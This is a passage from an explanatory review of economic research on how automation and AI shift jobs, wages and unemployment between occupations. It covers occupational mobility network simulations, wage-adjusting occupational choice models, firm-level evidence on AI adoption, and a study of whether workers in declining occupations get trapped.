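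They set the other two parameters separately. Earlier studies estimated that 19% of American workers change occupation in a year. Only unemployed people change occupation in the model, so with 6% of the workforce unemployed, the chance *r* of staying in the same occupation must be 0.55 to match that rate. There were no data on how quickly employers close the gap to their target, so the researchers set that speed at ten times the basic separation rate.

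The model sends all 19% through unemployment, but in reality many people move straight from one occupation to another. The estimate of *r* therefore probably overstates how willing unemployed people are to leave their occupation, which makes the model spread displaced workers too widely. The researchers acknowledge a similar weakness in the links, which record where people ended up but are used in the model as a guide to where people apply. Still, the moves in the finished simulation have a correlation of 0.97 with the real ones.

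The fitted model traces the anticlockwise loop, but the loop's direction depends on the basic separation and vacancy rates. When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues lowered the separation rate in small steps from 1.6% to 1.2% and raised the vacancy rate from 1.2% to 1.6%, the loop narrowed, reversed and widened again clockwise. They had picked the original rates because they matched an anticlockwise loop, so the simulated loop is weak evidence that the business cycle alone produced the real one after 2008.

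### Turning scores into lost and gained jobs

To simulate automation, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat each exposure score as the share of an occupation's working hours that machines take over. They then assume that everyone in the economy works shorter hours, so that the total number of jobs stays the same. If p is an occupation's score and p̄ the average score across all workers, the occupation's target number of jobs changes by the factor

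(1 − p) / (1 − p̄)

An occupation shrinks if its score is above the average and grows if it is below. For Frey and Osborne's scores, the average is roughly 0.55, judging by the occupations in the early version's tables. With that average, dispatchers and pharmacy aides, who both score about 0.72, lose around 38% of their jobs, while childcare, which scores 0.08, doubles in size.

The change follows an S-shaped curve over 30 years, with most of it happening within about 10. By the end, the same arithmetic shortens the average working week by 55%, for example from 40 hours to 18. The researchers call the reduction in hours a thought experiment and defend it by pointing out that, over the long run, hours have fallen while unemployment has shown no trend. That is a fair reason to expect some reduction, but not one this large within a generation. The scenario is best read as a test of what happens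 when demand moves between occupations on a very large scale.

The second scenario uses the 2018 scores for suitability for machine learning, divided by five to bring them between 0 and 1. These scores hardly vary, so an occupation one standard deviation above the average loses only about 7% of its jobs, although the average score of about 0.69 would imply an even shorter working week than Frey and Osborne's scores do. Because the model spreads the remaining hours over everyone, a technology that affects all occupations equally has no effect on unemployment in the model, however powerful it is.

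### Unemployment in the simulated economy

The researchers ran the model on the mobility network and then, with the same parameters, on the complete network. The table gives the results for Frey and Osborne's scores.

| | Mobility network | Complete network |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment before automation | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Unemployment at its peak | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Long-term unemployment before automation | 2.1% | 1.0% |
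| Long-term unemployment at its peak | 2.6% | about 1.0% |

Before any automation, restricted movement between occupations raises unemployment by 1.2 percentage points, or 29%, and moves the simulated Beveridge curve outwards, as a fall in matching efficiency would. The remaining 4.1% unemployment is partly due to a shortage of jobs. The basic rate of separations is higher than the basic rate of new vacancies, so filled and open jobs settle about 2.5% below the number that employers want. The unemployed therefore outnumber the vacancies even when every worker can do every job.

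Automation then adds 1.4 percentage points to unemployment on the mobility network and 0.6 on the complete one. Total demand for workers stays constant, so the rise comes entirely from workers having to move from shrinking occupations to growing ones. Long-term unemployment hardly changes on the complete network, where displaced workers spread across all occupations.

Once the change is over, unemployment on the mobility network settles at 5.10%, down from 5.28% at the start. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suspected that this was because neighbouring occupations tend to have similar scores. If so, automation first traps some people among shrinking occupations, and later leaves most jobs in a group of safe occupations with many links between them. When they shuffled the scores at random among the 464 occupations, the lasting fall in unemployment disappeared. It returned when they reassigned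 the same scores so that similar occupations got similar ones. The effect on unemployment therefore depends on where the exposed occupations lie in the network as well as how many there are, and a list of scores doesn't show where they lie.

The machine-learning scores produced no noticeable change in total unemployment.

### Equal scores, different results

Two occupations with the same score always have the same percentage change in unemployment on the complete network, but their changes can differ widely on the mobility network. For example, dispatchers and pharmacy aides both have a score of about 0.72, but in the published results automation raises long-term unemployment by 21% among dispatchers and lowers it by about 17% among pharmacy aides. Pharmacy aides can move into growing occupations fairly easily, while dispatchers can do so less easily.

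The early version has a full table of occupations, with slightly different figures from the published ones. A selection:

| Occupation | Score | Unemployment before automation | Change in unemployment rate | Change in long-term unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tool cutting operators | 0.90 | 2.8% | +62% | +297% |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 0.90 | 8.0% | +16% | +11% |
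| Dispatchers | 0.72 | 3.5% | +10% | +20% |
| Pharmacy aides | 0.72 | 3.6% | −2% | −19% |
| Statistical assistants | 0.66 | 3.0% | −3% | −22% |
| Electricians | 0.15 | 3.7% | +1% | +5% |
| Childcare workers | 0.08 | 5.0% | +3% | +7% |
| Physical therapists | 0.02 | 2.6% | −10% | −34% |

The percentage changes are relative to starting unemployment rates, which are mostly low. Childcare workers' unemployment rises from 5.0% to about 5.15% and dispatchers' from 3.5% to about 3.9%, while pharmacy aides' stays near 3.5%. The 62% change for machine tool operators and the 16% change for secretaries are closer in percentage points, at 1.7 and 1.3.

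The indirect effect on childcare workers is still not negligible, because other occupations with low scores mostly gain. Among occupations scoring below 0.1, the change in long-term unemployment ranges from a fall of 61% for audiologists to a rise of 16% for food service managers. Becoming an audiologist takes years of training, so workers from other occupations can't compete for the new vacancies. Childcare doubles in size, but its new openings attract so many applicants from other occupations that its workers end up slightly worse off, and most of the harm to them is the improvement they miss.

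Unemployment among electricians falls at first, as vacancies open, and rises later, when people displaced from neighbouring occupations start applying for those jobs. Someone who looked only at the first few years would conclude that electricians were benefiting.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues measured how the shape of the network affects each occupation as the difference between the percentage changes in unemployment on the mobility network and on the complete network. With Frey and Osborne's scores, the effect is more often harmful in occupations with low median pay, and almost all high-paid occupations do better on the mobility network. Frey and Osborne gave their highest scores mainly to low-paid work, so many displaced workers are in the same part of the network and compete for the same jobs. The relation to pay disappears with the 2018 machine-learning scores, which have little to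 do with pay. The result for low-paid workers therefore depends on both the network and the scenario, and it may not hold for language models, which affect a lot of office work.

### If the number of jobs is not constant

The simulation's boldest assumption is that the total number of jobs stays constant. The researchers tested it by letting the total end up 5% higher or 5% lower. With more jobs, unemployment rises less in nearly every occupation, and with fewer it rises more. The results change little for occupations with high exposure scores, but much more for those with low scores. So the direct losses depend mainly on the scores, while the results for workers who face only indirect losses, such as those in childcare, depend a good deal on the total demand for labour, which the researchers set and the simulation doesn't predict.

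*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) uses a much smaller simulation in which firms decide how many jobs there are. It has 300 people and 25 firms with eight positions each, in a single market without occupations. Both people and AI systems apply for jobs. People find openings through a matching function with an exponent of 0.5 and an efficiency of 0.6, while each AI system applies to five firms every period. A firm hires the cheapest adequate applicant. It dismisses a person if replacing them with AI would save more in wages over 12 periods than the dismissal costs. Firms also open a new position when they expect it to pay for itself. The amount of displacement is therefore a result of this simulation, whereas it is an input to the Oxford model.

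In the main case, with AI at 70% of the human wage, unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points. Fofanah then changed one condition at a time:

| Condition | Rise in unemployment, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Main case | 4.1 |
| Matching efficiency halved | 3.4 |
| Matching efficiency doubled | 4.8 |
| Customers respond weakly to lower prices (elasticity 1.5; main case 2) | 7.2 |
| Customers respond strongly (elasticity 8) | 0.3 |
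| AI costs as much as a person | 9.2 |
| Firms cannot change the number of positions | 23.7 |

Better matching makes displacement slightly worse, probably because the figures compare each market with the same market without AI, and good matching means more people have jobs to lose. This effect is small compared with that of demand. Cheap AI lets firms expand, from 250 positions to 312 in the main case, and people get some of the new jobs. When customers respond strongly enough to lower prices, the expansion makes up for almost all of the displacement. An AI system that costs as much as a person reduces human employment more than a cheap one, because firms expand less and AI still wins many of the openings by applying for all of them.

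Indirect losses occur here too, even though workers have no other occupations to move to. Allowing firms to dismiss workers adds 7.2 job losses to the 5.0 that occur when firms can replace people only through new hiring. Firms dismiss an average of 21.5 people per run, and 17.6 of them have work again by the end. That leaves about four without a job, so the other three or so of the 7.2 losses presumably fall on people who were never dismissed but lost out in a more crowded queue for jobs.

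Fofanah describes the parameters as stylised and makes no numerical estimates for real labour markets. Like the Oxford model, this one holds wages fixed. If pay could fall in occupations with many applicants, employers there might hire more people, and workers might look elsewhere sooner. Because they hold wages fixed, both simulations probably overstate unemployment and leave out lower pay for people who keep their jobs, which could be the larger harm.

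### Adding regions

The Oxford model also assumes that workers can move anywhere in the country at no cost. *Skill and spatial mismatches for sustainable development in Brazil* (Berryman, Bücker and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. Each point in its network is an occupation in one of 16 regions, such as store clerks in São Paulo, and the links come from Brazilian employment records for 2011 to 2019, which cover 409 occupations. The study isn't about AI. Its changes in demand come from a separate model of the Brazilian economy, which projects employment to 2030 if productivity grows by an extra 0.5% a year in either manufacturing or agriculture. Using these projections also avoids treating a technical score as a share of lost jobs.

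The pattern is the same as in the United States. Textile workers and clothing machinists in São Paulo face similar changes in demand in the manufacturing scenario, but the textile workers are barely affected because they can find work elsewhere. The machinists' unemployment rises because the occupations they could most easily move to are shrinking as well. When workers in the simulation could move freely between all occupations and regions, results hardly varied among groups with the same change in demand, and unemployment hardly changed.

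Agricultural workers, the lowest-paid group, do worst in both scenarios. Their unemployment rate rises by 1.9 percentage points in the manufacturing scenario and by 4.1 in the scenario where agriculture becomes more productive. Employers also struggle to find professionals. In the agricultural scenario, the share of professional jobs that have been vacant for six months or more rises by 2.7 points. The unfilled jobs and the unemployed people are in different parts of the network. Total unemployment changes little, so it doesn't reveal either problem.

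Differences between occupations account for 43% to 46% of the variation in unemployment in these results, and differences between regions for very little. Berryman and colleagues caution that the extra productivity growth was the same in every region, which made a small regional effect likely. The regional effect of AI might well be larger if firms in a few cities adopted it first. Workers in the records did mostly stay in the same region when they changed jobs, even more than they stayed in the same broad occupational group. The records leave out informal work and cover about two-thirds of the Brazilian labour force. The gap is widest in services, farming and industrial crafts, where many displaced workers would probably look for jobs.

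### A network that can change

Both models base the links between occupations on moves that workers made before the change, and keep those links fixed. This is hard to believe over 30 years of automation, and a retraining experiment by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues shows why it matters. They looked for pairs of occupations that share work activities, where automation clearly raised long-term unemployment in one and lowered it in the other. They then linked the two occupations in each pair, as if a training scheme had opened that route, and ran the model again, which reduced the harm.

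The idea that workers can feasibly move between occupations with shared activities comes from Mealy, del Rio-Chanona and Farmer. In *What you do at work matters* (2020), they measured how similar occupations are by comparing the work activities that O\*NET lists for each.

The hiring formula shows why such training can help without just shifting the losses to other workers. In an occupation with 20 vacancies and five applicants, each applicant has an 88% chance of a job. If five retrained people join them, the chance falls to 79%, and only about 12% of the jobs the newcomers get would have gone to the original five. That share was 46% in the crowded occupation with 20 applicants for 20 vacancies. Training people for childcare because its exposure score is low would therefore do much more harm to other applicants than training them for occupations where vacancies stay open. The experiment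 leaves out the cost and length of training, and some people will not finish it.

Automation might alter the routes between occupations even without any policy, and researchers disagree about the direction. Lee, Jeong and Lee (2024), in *Automation Will Set Occupational Mobility Free*, expect structural changes in the network to make movement easier. That is plausible if machines take over the specialised tasks that used to keep outsiders out, although this would also expose more people to competition. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) places exposure scores on a similar network and describes the opposite risk. If AI removes many jobs in a cluster of occupations that people pass through on the way to others, those routes could close and leave the labour market more divided. A simulation with fixed links cannot show either effect. Berryman and colleagues mention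 a British model by Fair and Guerrero that avoids this problem by generating the obstacles to moving inside the simulation instead of relying on past job changes.

### Checks on the parameters

The model makes many assumptions and was fitted to only one business cycle, so it could be matching the quirks of 2007 to 2018, a risk that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues acknowledge. When they reset the two basic rates without using the Beveridge curve, the exact numbers changed but the overall picture for occupations and the economy did not. They got similar results when they let the chance of staying in an occupation vary between occupations. Spreading automation over 20 years made the rise in unemployment larger, and spreading it over 40 made it smaller. Halving or doubling the speed at which employers adjust changed little, but much lower speeds gave unemployment above 15%, which the researchers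 rejected as unrealistic.

These checks show that the results do not depend on one choice of rates, but they cannot show that the rates are right. Lopes Alves, Dyer and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model*, applied a more systematic method to the same model. They ran it many times with different values for the separation rate, the vacancy rate and the chance of staying in an occupation, and trained a neural network to infer those values from the output. This method gives a range of likely values with a probability attached to each, whereas the original search gave a single best fit.

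Lopes Alves and colleagues had no real monthly figures for occupations, however, so they generated data by running the model with the 2021 values and checked whether the neural network could recover those values. It did, both in artificial labour markets and in the US one with all 464 occupations. Detailed occupation-level data, if someone collected them, would therefore probably be enough to determine the three values. The test gives no evidence about the true values, because the data came from the model itself. The version that gave the sharpest estimates also produced ranges that were too narrow. They wanted to use individual job moves as well, but storing the simulated moves for the full US market would have taken about 243 gigabytes, more than their machine could hold in memory.

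In the early version's table, the model puts unemployment before any automation at 6.0% among registered nurses and 3.6% among roofers. The real order is surely the reverse, because roofing is seasonal and hospitals are usually short of nurses. The model also gives a large mixed group of managers 10.1%, more than cashiers. It uses the same basic separation rate and the same chance of staying for every occupation, and the starting rates in the table rise mostly with the size of the occupation. The percentage changes for particular jobs, including dispatchers and pharmacy aides, start from these rates, so they are poor forecasts. The finding that equal scores can lead to different outcomes is better supported, since it appears with two sets of scores, in two countries and under every reported set of parameters. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to fit the model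 to each occupation's employment changes in past recessions.

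## Estimated models in which wages adjust

Pay never changes in the Oxford simulation. If it can fall, childcare centres may take on more of the displaced typists. Suppose the centres in a town employ 1,000 people and 90 typists want to join them. How far pay has to fall depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which employers expand a workforce when its pay drops by 1%. With an elasticity of 1.34, the centres hire all 90 once pay is about 6% lower. No jobs are lost indirectly, but the 1,000 existing staff each lose about 6% of their pay, or about 62 full salaries in total. Centres and parents gain that money. Where a minimum wage or a pay agreement prevents the cut, some typists stay out of work and people queue for childcare jobs again.

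Economists estimate effects of this kind with occupational choice models, which work roughly like this:

1. Every worker has some level of productivity in every occupation, and could earn the going wage there multiplied by that productivity.
2. Workers take the job in which they earn most, after subtracting any cost of switching, such as retraining.
3. A technology reduces demand for one occupation and its wage falls. People who were only slightly better off there leave. People who are much better at it than at anything else stay and take the cut.
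4. The people who leave push down wages in the occupations they enter, so some of the workers there move on as well.
5. Wages settle when, in every occupation, employers want as many people as are willing to work there.

In the simplest versions of these models nobody is unemployed, so all of the harm appears as lower pay, and the models can't explain a queue for jobs. Their advantage is that researchers use real workers' wages and job choices to estimate how readily people move between occupations.

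### How a wage cut spreads

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, divide American workers into groups by traits such as education, age and sex. Each group does the tasks at which it has an advantage, and machines do the rest. When machines take over some of a group's tasks, its members compete for the tasks of other groups. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50% to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to relative wage declines among groups that specialised in routine tasks in fast-automating industries.

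They track the competition with a propagation matrix, a table of how a shock to each group affects the pay of every group. As an invented example, take two groups of equal size, office workers and care workers. Automation would cut office workers' pay by 10% if they could do no other work, and it leaves demand for care workers unchanged. For each percentage point by which office pay falls behind care pay, employers move enough tasks to office workers to raise their pay by half a point and lower care pay by half a point. Pay settles with office workers down 7.5% and care workers down 2.5%, because a 5-point gap shifts 2.5 points of the loss from office workers to care workers.

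| | Shock to office workers | Shock to care workers |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on office pay | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Effect on care pay | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Multiplying the 10% shock by the matrix's first column gives each group's loss. If the groups did not compete, the matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and office workers would lose the full 10%. If they competed perfectly, every entry would be 0.5 and both groups would lose 5%. An exposure score can at best measure the shock, which here is 10% for one group and zero for the other. If automation also hit care work by 10%, both groups would lose the full 10%, because neither could do better by switching occupations.

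The full calculation also includes gains from higher output and changes in the size of industries, which can raise pay. But even the small case shows a problem with studies that compare exposed and unexposed workers. They would correctly measure the 5-point gap between the two groups but miss the 2.5% that the unexposed workers lost. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) point out that simple statistical comparisons ignore effects that spread through the whole labour market, and explain how to estimate these effects with a structural model.

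### Skills that are close together

Tianyu Fan's *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) covers 306 occupations. A matrix of every pair would have more than 90,000 entries, and nobody has the data to estimate them one by one. Models usually assume that all pairs of occupations are equally easy to move between once their size is taken into account, much like the complete network in the simulations. Fan instead describes each occupation by its mix of cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills, taken from O\*NET, and lets people move more easily between occupations with similar mixes. That leaves four numbers to estimate, one that governs movement between skills and three that measure how well each skill transfers from one occupation to another.

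Fan estimated the model's four parameters from earlier decades of automation by robots, machinery and ordinary software. A long-running household survey followed the same people in the same occupation between 1976 and 2019. Over that period, pay in an occupation where machines could do every task fell by about 45% relative to one where they could do none. Comparing occupational averages gives a fall of only about 26%, because the people who stay in a shrinking occupation tend to be those who are good at it. Fan then chose the parameters so that the model matched the employment changes of eight demographic groups between 1980 and 2000 as closely as possible.

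Under the usual shortcut, a 1% rise in an occupation's relative pay draws in about 3.1% more workers. In Fan's version, the figure is 1.1% for movement across skills, compared with 4.8% among cognitive occupations, 4.4% among interpersonal ones and 2.1% among manual ones. The cross-skill estimate for white women alone is very imprecise, at 2.3 with a standard error of 2.1. The method also assumes that the occupations machines could take over did not become more or less attractive to workers for some other reason, which is a strong assumption for decades in which many women were entering paid work.

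Fan illustrates the model with two cognitive and two manual occupations of equal size. The table below uses the same set-up and the estimated numbers, but applies the cognitive transfer rate to both pairs. The job titles are only labels. In each row, pay in the affected occupations would fall by 10% if nobody could move. The figures leave out the rise in output, which raises all wages by the same proportion.

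| Demand falls for | Data analysts | Financial analysts | Welders | Builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysts only | −5.0% | −2.8% | −1.1% | −1.1% |
| Data and financial analysts | −7.7% | −7.7% | −2.3% | −2.3% |
| Data analysts and welders | −6.1% | −3.9% | −6.1% | −3.9% |

In the first row, financial analysts' pay falls by 2.8% although demand for their own work hasn't changed. The childcare worker has the same problem, but here it takes the form of lower pay. Data analysts lose the most in the second row, where the occupation they could most easily move to is also hit. They lose less in the third row, where the same total shock is spread over unrelated occupations.

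AI looks more like the second row. Fan had ChatGPT judge whether generative AI could do each of 19,200 O\*NET tasks without human intervention, which is a harder test than halving the time. About 6,000 passed. Economists have an exposure of 0.86 and licensed practical nurses 0.08, and exposed occupations generally rely heavily on cognitive skill. Fan then split the pattern of exposure into independent parts and ranked them by how easily workers could escape each one. The part hardest to escape accounts for 44% of the variation in AI exposure, compared with 23% for older automation. Competition from Chinese imports and population ageing were spread more widely, leaving displaced workers with better alternatives.

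Fan uses "pass-through" for the share of a shock that ends up in wages. It is the fall in pay after people have moved, divided by the fall that would have occurred if nobody had moved. Both are measured relative to the average wage, which is why these percentages are lower than the table suggests. Pass-through ranges from 20% to 50% across occupations and averages about 35% for automation and 37% for AI. The usual shortcut gives 30% for every occupation, so the average difference is modest. The difference is larger for production workers hit by automation, whose pass-through reaches 45%. A shock that would have cut their relative pay by 30% if nobody had moved cuts it by 13.5%, while the usual shortcut predicts 9%.

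Moving to another occupation helps some workers a little. For workers whose pay in their old occupation falls by about a third, Fan estimates that switching recovers 20% of the loss if automation was the cause and 27% if it was AI, because cognitive skills transfer better than manual ones. The AI case is then equivalent to a pay cut of about 25%. Past automation also hit some groups much harder than others. Without any switching, Black men would have lost about 5% relative to white men, and Hispanic men and women more than 4%. Switching gave every group back between 1.2% and 1.5%, so it did little to close the gaps.

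For AI, pass-through is highest among the least exposed occupations. Their relative pay rises by 40% to 45% of what it would if nobody changed occupation, because displaced cognitive workers cannot easily move into manual work, where demand has shifted. In this model, a low score is therefore reassuring if the occupation is also far from the exposed ones, but much less so if it is close to them, as with the financial analysts in the first row of the table.

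Movement between occupations also absorbs less of a shift in demand when the shift is fast. In a second version of the model, with 15 groups of occupations and a cost of switching, movement absorbed about two-thirds of the shift that automation has caused since 1985. Fan then assumed that AI would cause an equally large shift by 2030. In that scenario, movement absorbs less than a third of the shift at first and another third over the following decades. Pay in highly exposed occupations falls sharply until 2030 and recovers slowly, and switching makes up for about a third of the losses during the transition.

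Fan's AI results all assume that AI affects wages by as much per unit of exposure as past automation did. The calculation uses no data on what AI has done to wages, and it rules out the possibility that AI raises demand for the people who use it. The estimates of how workers move are better supported, and Fan regards the resulting pass-through as conservative. The main version assumes that being good at a job makes the work easier. If it also makes the worker produce more, pass-through in the occupations most exposed to automation rises to between 60% and 65%.

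### Generalists and specialists

Two people in the same occupation have the same exposure score but can have very different prospects if that occupation declines. Suppose a specialist translator earns 120 in translation and could earn 80 elsewhere, while a generalist could earn 100 in either. Translation pay then drops by 20%. The specialist now earns 96, still more than 80, so the specialist stays and loses the full 20%. The generalist would earn only 80 by staying, so the generalist moves and earns 100 minus the cost of switching.

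*AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes* (Koca, 2025) estimates a model in which wages adjust, using the records of a 2% sample of people in Germany from 1998 to 2021. The model has 34 broad occupations. No one works in all 34, so the records can't show what any one person would earn in each. Koca therefore assumed four types of worker, each with its own pattern of strengths, and inferred each person's probable type from their wages and job changes. Two types turned out to be specialists and two generalists. The estimated cost of switching occupations ranges from about 16% of the average wage for people leaving farming to slightly more than 100% for people leaving business management.

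Koca then used a language model to score which tasks AI can automate, and simulated the consequences. The generalist types gained relative to the specialists. The model has only four types of worker, and a worker's type never changes, so nobody becomes less specialised by learning on the job. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) lets workers build up skills as they work, and allows AI to augment tasks as well as automate them.

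Koca warns in the introduction of indirect harm to incumbents, the people already working in the occupations that exposed workers enter. But Koca did not measure incumbents' losses separately, and the simulation does not really show them, because average pay rises and the losses are only relative. The largest flow of workers is from manufacturing and construction, the least exposed group, into business, law and administration, the most exposed. If incumbents face extra competition there, they are office workers with high exposure scores.

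### Why exposure can raise pay

The flow runs that way because Koca's model assumes that AI does the automated tasks at no cost and that people spend the time saved on the remaining tasks. If AI automates a share m of an occupation's tasks, each worker's output is multiplied by 1/(1 − m). Output per worker is therefore about 2.4 times as high in business management, which has a score of 0.59, and about 1.3 times as high for drivers, who have a score of 0.21.

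The effect on pay depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Take an occupation where output per worker doubles and the number of workers stays the same. If customers buy 2% more for every 1% cut in price, the price has to fall by 29% to sell the extra output, and each worker earns 41% more. If they buy only 0.5% more, the price falls by 75% and pay is halved. Koca assumes that customers readily switch between the outputs of different occupations, which is why exposed workers do well. A parallel Danish study by Smeets, Tian and Traiberman assumes that the outputs of different sectors are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.2. Lower-income workers in that study end up worse off in absolute terms, and Koca thinks the low elasticity probably explains most of the disagreement.

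Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, use three elasticities to explain how better machines affect workers. Broadly, better machines raise demand for the people who work alongside them if customers respond to lower prices more strongly than firms replace people with machines, and reduce it if the replacement is stronger. The third elasticity, how easily workers change occupation, determines the size of the effects on relative wages.

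### Evidence from firms that adopted AI

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measured firms' use of AI between 2010 and 2023 rather than assuming an AI shock. They used online résumés to find the employees who built AI applications at each firm, and language models to extract what those applications were for. They then compared these descriptions with O\*NET tasks to measure each occupation's exposure in each firm and year. Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers used the fact that some firms happened to have always recruited from universities that later produced many AI graduates, which made AI cheaper for them to adopt.

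An occupation's share of its firm's employment fell by about 14.5% over five years when its average exposure was one standard deviation higher, but rose by about 7.5% when its exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks. A basic customer service chatbot, for example, handles part of nearly every task a service agent does, while software that files expense reports takes over one task entirely and leaves more time for the others. The jobs affected could have the same average exposure, and most exposure scores provide only that average.

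Hampole and colleagues found that, within firms, highly exposed, well-paid occupations shrank by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed. But firms that adopted AI also grew faster in revenue, profits and employment, and so hired more people in exposed occupations. Counting this growth turned the loss into a slight gain. The share of employment in business, financial and engineering occupations still fell by nearly 2% over five years.

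Workers outside the exposed occupations can benefit when their employer grows, but they can also lose without any displaced worker applying for their job. Food preparation has little direct exposure to AI, yet its share of employment fell because restaurants and similar employers adopt less AI and so grow more slowly. Neither an exposure score nor an occupational mobility network would pick up this indirect effect of firm growth. A falling share does not necessarily mean fewer jobs, however. The résumé method misses firms that buy AI from outside, and the data mostly predate generative AI. Adopting firms may also have grown partly by taking business from competitors, and people who lost jobs at those competitors would count as harmed by AI too.

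*Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, links a survey of firms to tax records to study firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022. The most exposed tenth of workers had wage growth 2 to 3 percentage points higher than their less exposed colleagues and were no more likely to be laid off. But at firms that were shedding staff, exposed workers' wage growth two years after adoption was roughly 6 to 7 points lower.

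Chequer and colleagues also built a model with unemployment, retraining and job search. Even when they made AI far cheaper to adopt and raised exposure ninefold over 20 years, long-run unemployment stayed below 6.5%. This result depends on their assumption that AI needs a continuing supply of data from people doing the work, which keeps those people valuable to employers. If AI can learn a job without such data, the forecast is too optimistic.

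### Who loses in each model

| Study | Source of the AI effect | Who loses | Less exposed workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | Assumed to match past automation | Cognitive workers in exposed occupations | Relative pay rises, most of all in occupations that cognitive workers can't easily enter |
| Koca | Assumed to make workers more productive | Specialists, relative to generalists | Many move into exposed occupations |
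| Hampole and colleagues | Measured, 2010 to 2023 | Business, financial and engineering occupations | Some lose share because their employers adopt less AI |
| Chequer and colleagues | Measured for adoption in 2021–22, assumed for the next 20 years | Exposed workers at shrinking firms | Slower wage growth on average than exposed colleagues |

Fan and Koca agree that exposure alone doesn't determine who is hurt, but they disagree about almost everything else, mostly because they assume different shocks. Fan assumes that AI removes demand from exposed occupations, so workers try to leave them, while Koca assumes that AI makes those occupations more productive, so workers try to enter them. Neither assumption comes from data on AI. The measured effects through 2023 fall between the two, with strong substitution within occupations roughly offset by firm growth, but AI was far weaker then than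 it is today.

The models use data to estimate how workers move between occupations, and these estimates agree in direction. People who can do only one kind of work well, or whose best alternatives also face falling demand, bear more of the loss when demand for their work falls. There is weaker evidence for losses among incumbents in unexposed occupations. Every model in which displaced workers can move and wages can fall implies such losses, but none of these studies reports a separate estimate of them. The 2.8% figure for financial analysts comes from a hypothetical 10% shock. Estimating the actual loss would require data on where workers go when they leave exposed occupations.

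## Records of where workers in exposed occupations go

Researchers estimate which occupations workers are likely to move to, using either past job changes or the overlap in skills and activities between occupations.

### Two maps of possible moves

The occupational mobility networks behind the Oxford and Brazilian simulations record job changes. Researchers measure overlap between occupations by comparing descriptions of the work. By this measure, two occupations are close if people in them do similar things, even if no one has ever moved between them. In the method of Mealy, del Rio-Chanona and Farmer, a shared activity counts for more if few occupations involve it, so taking blood samples would bring two jobs much closer together than answering the phone would.

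A map of shared activities and a map of recorded moves can give different results for the same pair of jobs. Nurses and care assistants share many activities, so the first map places them close together. But a care assistant needs years of training and a licence to become a nurse, and a nurse would have to take a large pay cut to become a care assistant. Typists and childcare workers share very few activities, yet a typist can take a childcare job because the entry requirements are low. A map of shared activities will therefore tend to miss occupations that almost anyone can enter, where indirect losses seem most likely.

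Records of job changes can make a route between occupations look closed just because nobody was hiring at the end of it during the survey years. The samples can also be too small. Song, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, started with 46,765 Americans who had changed occupation and 454 occupations that each of them could have entered. That is fewer than one person for every four possible routes, too few to estimate each route separately, so they grouped the occupations by their prospects instead.

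### Is there a mobility trap?

Song and colleagues studied whether people in exposed occupations with poor prospects can get out of them. They used data for 2018 to 2024 from an annual supplement to the Current Population Survey, the main US household survey. Interviewers ask whether a person's current job is the same as the longest job they held in the previous calendar year. This avoids an error in the monthly survey, where coders may classify an unchanged job differently and make the worker appear to have changed occupation.

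They call an occupation declining if the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected its employment to fall over the next ten years. A fall of 1% or 2% is enough, depending on the edition of the projections, but the average for declining occupations was about 9%. Employers still hire in these occupations. The Bureau expected computer programming to lose 18,300 of its 185,700 jobs between 2020 and 2030, but also to have about 9,700 openings a year as programmers retired or changed occupations.

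The sample contains about 244,000 workers in occupations with exposure scores above 0.5. According to the appendix to *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, the score gives full weight to tasks that need added software. The average O\*NET occupation scores 0.547, so "high exposure" here covers roughly half the labour market.

Workers in declining and stable occupations left at the same rate, 10.1% a year, compared with 9.5% for workers in growing occupations. The groups differed mainly in where the leavers went.

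| Occupation left | Entered a declining occupation | Entered a stable one | Entered a growing one | Odds of declining over growing, adjusted for size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | 38% | 34% | 28% | 5.2 |
| Stable | 23% | 47% | 29% | 3.4 |
| Growing | 18% | 33% | 50% | 1.9 |

Song and colleagues describe the main result, in the top row, as people in declining occupations being 5.2 times more likely to enter another declining occupation than a growing one. But the raw shares are 38% and 28%, a ratio of only 1.4. The 5.2 comes from a statistical model that allows for the size of each destination. It means that a leaver choosing between one declining and one growing occupation with the same number of jobs would be 5.2 times as likely to enter the declining one.

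Growing occupations in the data have about twice as many jobs in total as declining ones, which by a rough calculation raises the ratio from 1.4 to 2.8. The rest of the gap is probably because the odds in the model vary with age, sex, race, education and year, so 5.2 applies to one reference type of worker, not the average worker.

People leaving stable occupations also lean towards declining ones, with odds of 3.4, so only a factor of about 1.5 in the 5.2 is particular to those leaving a declining occupation. Even that factor may reflect moves between similar jobs rather than AI. Compared with people leaving stable occupations, those leaving declining occupations have 1.65 times the odds of choosing a declining occupation over a stable one, and those leaving growing occupations have 1.64 times the odds of choosing a growing one. One would expect these ratios to be about equal if people move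 to similar work and similar work has similar prospects. For example, a data entry keyer might become a billing clerk, and a web developer might become a software developer. Song and colleagues did not include a measure of similarity between occupations, so they cannot tell whether workers are stuck in declining occupations or are just moving to similar jobs.

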